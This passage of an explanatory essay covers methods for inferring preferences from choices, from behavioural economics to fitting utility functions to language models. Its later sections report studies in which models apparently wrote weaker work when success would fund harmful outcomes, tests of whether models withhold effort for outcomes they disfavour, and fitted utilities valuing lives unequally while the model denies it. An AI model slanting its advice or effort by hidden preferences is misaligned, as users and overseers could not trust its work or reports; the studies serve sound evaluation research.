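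Learning the planner had a drawback. All the methods in the table used a neural network that could only approximate planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with a nearly exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour, the share rose from 86.9% to 98.1% for the perfect agent and also rose for all five biased agents without noise. For noisy agents, the nearly exact planner usually did much worse than the network, and the share fell to 8.7% for two of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers need something between learning everything and assuming everything, at least until networks plan better.

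The method also assumes that a person makes the same mistakes in different tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. A person whose smoking is a mistake may still play excellent chess. Even when the rewards of some tasks are known, the observer must have learned them from something other than behaviour, since a chess player could be trying to lose to her nephew. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of behaviour, learned or written by hand, will ever be completely correct.

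### Discarding some of the choices

Economists who study welfare have tried to avoid modelling the whole planner. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right but look left out of habit, so their mistake isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car. An observer can leave such choices out and infer preferences from the rest.

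In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If a smoker accepts cigarettes in the pub and refuses them at breakfast, neither smoking nor refusing is better by this rule. If the observer discards the pub choices, refusing ranks higher, and if the observer discards the breakfast choices, smoking does. To decide which to discard, the observer needs evidence beyond the choices themselves that the smoker was mistaken on one of these occasions, for example that he had misunderstood what was on offer.

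Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use people's choices between bets to find their mistakes. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times, and a woman would rather have £9 if it lands tails next than £10 if it lands heads. If she cares only about the money, she must think the chance of tails is at least 10/19, or about 53%. She is wrong about the coin, and a helper who knows this can choose the £10 bet for her. This assumes that she doesn't simply enjoy winning on tails, which is easy to accept for a coin. The method helps with the smoker only if he is wrong about a fact, such as the risk of cancer, and he may know that risk precisely.

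LessWrong's *utility extraction* describes a proposal by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm that relies on neuroscience. The brain appears to value options in at least two ways, one based on habit and past rewards and the other on deliberation about consequences. The observer would treat inconsistent choices as cases where habit had overruled deliberation, and neuroscience might predict when this happens. This fits the smoker well. But knowing which process produced a choice doesn't show that the deliberate one reflects the person's preferences. Someone who is kind out of habit, but selfish whenever she stops to calculate, might not want the observer to treat her kindness as a mistake.

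### Scoring goals by how well the agent achieves them

A different approach keeps all the choices and changes what the observer optimises. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed judging a utility function by its length and by how well the agent does under it. One way to write the score is

−log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well as the agent) − bits for the utility function.

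Policies with shorter programs come up more often in the random draw. Suppose only one random policy in a million would do as well as the agent by some utility function. That rarity adds about 20 bits to the function's score, and the function's length is subtracted, so if it takes 12 bits to write, its score is about 8.

This score deals with all three degenerate accounts. If everything has a utility of 0, the function scores nothing for achievement, because every policy does equally well. The same is true if the agent hates everything it does, because every policy does at least as well. A function that rewards the agent for exactly what it does scores many bits for achievement, because almost no other policy does as well, but writing the function takes about as many bits. Its total score is therefore roughly zero, which is lower than the score of any function that the agent achieves well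 for its length.

The score works by assuming that people are good at getting what they want, and the smoker may not be. Suppose "smokes whenever he can" takes 12 bits and one random policy in a million does as well as he does, for a score of 8. "Stays healthy" takes 15 bits and one random policy in four does as well, for a score of −13. The observer concludes that he wants to smoke. A longer record might help if he also exercises, eats well and pays for courses on quitting, since a concern for health would explain more of what he does. The score also depends on how the observer draws the random policies.

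*Agents and Devices* (Laurent Orseau and colleagues, 2018) addresses whether to describe a system as pursuing goals at all, before asking what those goals are. An observer uses Bayes' rule to compare explanations of the system as an agent, with a goal and a way of planning, against explanations of it as a device that maps inputs to outputs. If the observed behaviour has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ under the best agent explanations and 2⁻⁷⁰ under the best device explanations, and the observer started with even odds, the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 that the system is an agent. Such a result could count against the smoker acting purely by habit. However, the observer must still assume how agents turn goals into actions, so the comparison can't separate the smoker's goals from his mistakes.

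### Looking inside the decision

In Yudkowsky's original question, the observer has a model of how the person decides, which could settle some cases that behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both reward functions, although they are exact opposites.

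If the observer could read the procedure in her head, they might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half. She would then seem to be playing for money. If it uses Bob's manner and calls when her chance is below a half, she would seem to want him to win. But the observer has to know which part of the procedure stands for "chance of winning", and brains have no labels. (With a real Alice, the observer could also wait for a hand where she knows Bob's cards, though interpreting what she did then would require assumptions of its own.)

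An observer who understood every part of the procedure might still not find a consistent set of preferences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that behavioural economists tacitly picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the shell causes the mistakes, and the economist tries to remove it to find out what the agent wants. Infante and his colleagues see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

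They consider a man in a cafeteria who takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might still feel more like eating whatever is in front of him, without any error of reasoning. Removing his mistakes would then leave the observer with two preferences and no reason to choose between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a related doubt, since they think people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they need them, instead of looking up an existing ranking.

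The doubt affects some mistakes much more than others. We can know that the American visitor would rather not be hit by a car without finding a rational agent inside her, because she would say so before and after crossing, and so would almost anyone else. The smoker is a harder case because in the morning he may sincerely want to quit, and after dinner he may sincerely want a cigarette, without being mistaken either time.

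## Checking a recovered utility function on new choices

After fitting a utility function and deciding which choices to treat as mistakes, an observer still has to test the function. The easiest check is to predict more choices of the same kind. The observer can then predict choices from new menus or at new prices, measure the same preferences with a different method, and finally ask the agent whether the function is right. A function can pass the easier checks and still fail the harder ones, which are usually closer to how a helper will use it.

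### Held-out choices of the same kind

The observer sets some of the choices aside, fits the function to the rest, and counts how many of the held-out choices it predicts. This exposes a function that only reproduces the choices it was fitted to, because it can't predict a basket that isn't among them.

The observer should hold back whole questions, not just some of the answers to each. If someone answers each question ten times and the observer fits the function to nine of those answers, a simple table of the nine will predict the tenth very well, even though it can't predict answers to new questions.

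The observer also needs something to compare the score with. The bus-and-train commuter took the slower train on 50% of the mornings when it ran, and the express on 73%. Even the correct function can therefore predict only about 61.5% of her choices, and an observer who insisted on 90% would reject it. With 40 held-out mornings, the correct function should get about 25 right. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well 8% of the time, so the observer needs more mornings.

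Held-out choices can't separate two utility functions that make the same predictions for every menu of the kind the observer has seen. For example, if the observer has only seen a commuter choose between the bus and the train, he can't learn from those choices that trams make her travel-sick, however many mornings he records.

### Inconsistency and misspecification

A function may predict badly because the person is inconsistent, in which case no utility function would do well. Or the observer may have chosen the wrong formula, which economists call misspecification. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, worked out how to measure the two separately for purchases:

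1. For each purchase, find the cheapest basket that the function ranks at least as high as the one she bought. If it would have cost £8 and she spent £10, she wasted 20% of her money by this function's standards.
2. Square the wasted shares, average them and take the square root. This is the total waste.
3. Find the lowest total waste that any well-behaved utility function could achieve for the same purchases. This is her inconsistency.
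4. Subtract it from the total waste. The remainder is misspecification.

The observer doesn't have to try every function in step 3, because Halevy and colleagues prove that the lowest total equals an index Varian proposed in 1990. Varian's index resembles Afriat's efficiency index but allows a different amount of waste on each purchase. It can still be slow to calculate for a long and inconsistent record.

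The consumer who bought (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) wasted 20% both times if the observer scores baskets as loaves × portions, so her total waste is 20%. Some other functions fit the second purchase exactly and imply waste arbitrarily close to 20% on the first. Their total waste is close to √(0.04/2), or 14.1%, and no function can go lower. Her inconsistency therefore accounts for 14.1 percentage points of the total, and the multiplication rule accounts for the other 5.9.

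Halevy and colleagues applied the method to data from Choi and colleagues' Berkeley experiment, in which people divided tokens between two accounts. Their formula had two parameters, one for how sharply the utility of money bends and one for any extra weight on the better or worse payout. One subject never violated GARP, but under the formula she wasted 13.22% of her money, all of it due to misspecification. Another violated GARP 114 times but wasted 5.63%, of which 2.88 points were due to inconsistency and 2.75 to misspecification. The formula therefore described the inconsistent subject much better than the consistent one.

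They then ran a similar experiment with 203 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, and could calculate inconsistency exactly or almost exactly for 200 of them. Misspecification made up more than nine tenths of the total waste for 149 of the 200. This is partly automatic, because 92 people passed GARP and so had no inconsistency, which means all their waste was misspecification. But misspecification also made up more than nine tenths of the total for 57 of the other 108, and at least half for everyone.

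Making a formula more general can never increase its misspecification, so an observer who used this measure alone would always choose the most flexible formula. To guard against that, the observer can check how much misspecification increases under a simpler formula. Expected utility theory is a special case of the two-parameter formula, with no extra weight on either payout. Restricting the formula to this case increased misspecification by less than a tenth for 80 of the 196 people whom the two-parameter formula described reasonably well.

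### New menus

The Vancouver experiment also tested the fitted functions on a different kind of choice. After each person had divided tokens on 22 budget lines, a computer immediately fitted the two-parameter formula to their choices in two ways. One method minimised wasted money. The other, a standard one, minimised the distance between the allocations the person chose and those the formula predicted. The computer then offered the person nine choices between a certain payment and a gamble, selecting pairs for which the two fitted functions ranked the options differently.

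The functions fitted by wasted money predicted 54% of these 1,827 choices, and those fitted by distance predicted the other 46%. The computer left out every pair on which the functions agreed, so these figures don't measure how well either method predicts choices in general. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the money-based one would occur about 4 times in 10,000. The difference was larger for the 29 people who liked small gambles according to both functions, with the money-based functions predicting 62.5% of their choices.

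More budget lines of the same kind might not have shown which function was better. Halevy and colleagues simulated two people with different attitudes to gambling who make identical choices on all 22 lines. Both behave roughly as if they guaranteed themselves 10 tokens and bet the rest on the cheaper account. Their preferences differ over allocations that neither would pick from any budget line. A direct choice between a safe payment and a gamble can reveal the difference.

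### A neural utility function for purchases

An observer who worries about misspecification can replace the formula with a neural network. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) does this with a method called PEARL (Preference Extraction and Reward Learning). For each purchase, PEARL finds the cheapest basket that the current function ranks at least as high as the one the shopper bought, and compares its cost with what she spent. It then adjusts the function to reduce the difference, and repeats. Halevy and colleagues use the same difference, as a share of spending, to measure waste.

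The network can represent complicated relationships between goods, but its design guarantees that more is better and that the function is concave, as in Afriat's construction. To test it, Grześkiewicz simulated a shopper who always spends 40% of her money on one good and 60% on another. PEARL used 128 of her purchases to fit the function and predicted the other 32:

| Function that PEARL fitted | Typical error in units of the goods |
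|---|---|
| The correct formula, with unknown spending shares | 0.002 |
| Concave networks, three versions | 0.009, 0.197 and 0.340 |
| Ordinary networks, two versions | 15.1 and 24.3 |

The ordinary networks' errors were roughly as large as the purchases. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the assumption about the function's shape, which was true of the simulated shopper.

Grześkiewicz reports that PEARL also beat a set of standard prediction methods when the simulated purchases contained noise. But the reported results come from synthetic data, in which a utility function generates the purchases before any noise is added. They show that PEARL can find such a function when one exists, but not that a real shopper has one or would follow it at prices outside the range in the data. PEARL also treats any departure from the predicted basket as a shock to demand, so an observer who assumes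 the wrong kind of function could mistake the function's errors for changes in the shopper's taste.

### Fitting utilities to language models

Language models are a useful test case because researchers can ask them thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation. The GARP tests on language models used a few kinds of budget. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

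The fitted model is a version of Thurstone's in which each outcome has its own average utility and its own amount of noise. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts a 76% chance of choosing the better outcome. Raising one of the standard deviations to 3 lowers that chance to 62%.

The fitted utilities predicted the models' choices more accurately as the models got larger. Larger models also had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

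Mazeika and colleagues then elicited the same preferences with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared each reply with the fitted utilities of all the possible answers. The largest models named the highest-ranked answer more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities don't depend entirely on the two-option format, although the result is less impressive if each question allowed only a few answers. The models were still only answering questions about what they would choose.

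Accuracy can also be high because the questions are easy. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) used the same method to study what OpenAI's GPT-5.1 prefers in teaching. He wrote 144 scenarios and asked about all 10,296 pairs ten times each. The fitted function matched 92.79% of the model's preferences, and 99.78% of the sets of three scenarios he sampled contained no cycle. The function has only 288 adjustable numbers, too few to store the answer to every pair. But a third of the scenarios followed a principle of good teaching and another third broke one, so many of the pairs may have been easy. The accuracy on pairs where both scenarios show good teaching would be more informative.

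A fitted function may also not apply to a later version of the same model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fitted utilities over 500 items before and after training models on invented documents that described a particular behaviour, such as a special concern for animal welfare. In Qwen3-14B, the average fitted probability of choosing the preferred item fell from about 83% to 67%. After training like this, a developer would have to measure the preferences again.

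### Whether the preferences affect effort

We expect a person who badly wants an outcome to work for it, and to say so when asked. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of language models. They first used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utility functions to the choices of seven models. The outcomes were political policies and saving various numbers of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species. The functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

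The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote two entries for each task, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models then judged which entry was better, without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

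Across 8,400 pairs, the entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay.

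The judges might have been unable to detect better work, or the models might have been doing their best every time. Zhou and Ackerman tested these explanations by changing other parts of the prompt:

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
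| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better work, and the judges could recognise it. The last row shows that the promised outcome also affected the models, which wrote worse entries when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The models' own preferences may have had a small effect, but the experiment rules out one anywhere near as large as the effect of encouragement.

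Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities are not desires that motivate the models, and that preferences which look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is well supported for this kind of task. The second is less secure, because a preference can affect decisions without affecting effort. A professional translator may work equally well for two charities but still recommend the one she prefers when someone asks where to donate. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that language models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the latest frontier models, because of the cost.

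These functions predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy, but that alone did not show that they would predict the models' behaviour in general. A developer who wants to know whether a model will slant its advice or hold back effort should test its advice and its work directly.

### The agent's own verdict

The observer can also ask the agent whether the function is right. A list of weights means little to most people, so it is better to ask about particular consequences. For example, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. The disagreement shows that the function doesn't capture everything the model expresses about the subject. It leaves open which answer is more authoritative, since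 training could have shaped the denial as easily as the choices.

What people choose can differ from what they say they want, and the difference matters a great deal to any online platform that learns from its users' behaviour. Suppose a video site offers a woman an angry political clip and a cooking lesson, and she picks the clip 70% of the time. A logit model then gives the clip a utility 0.85 higher than the lesson. But when the site asks her the next day which kind of video she was glad to have watched, she names the cooking lesson 80% of the time, and the same formula gives the lesson a utility 1.39 higher. The function fitted to her viewing will keep predicting 70% of her held-out choices, however many the site collects, so testing it on those choices will not reveal the disagreement.

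Her verdict may also be wrong. She may name the cooking lesson because it sounds more respectable, or she may have forgotten how much she enjoyed the clip. The site could get more evidence by letting her choose on Sunday what it will show her during the week. If she picks cooking lessons again, embarrassment about the survey is a less likely explanation, though she might still be wrong about what she will enjoy when she is tired on Thursday evening. As with the smoker, someone has to decide which of these choices should count.

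Asking is more useful when the agent can correct a specific decision. With bread at £4, cheese at £3 and £48 to spend, the delivery service using the multiplication rule would order 6 loaves and 8 portions of cheese. Before relying on the rule, it could send one such order and let the shopper exchange items at those prices. If she exchanges three loaves for four more portions of cheese, the service learns that the rule fails at prices it had not seen before, and she only has to make one exchange to correct the mistake.
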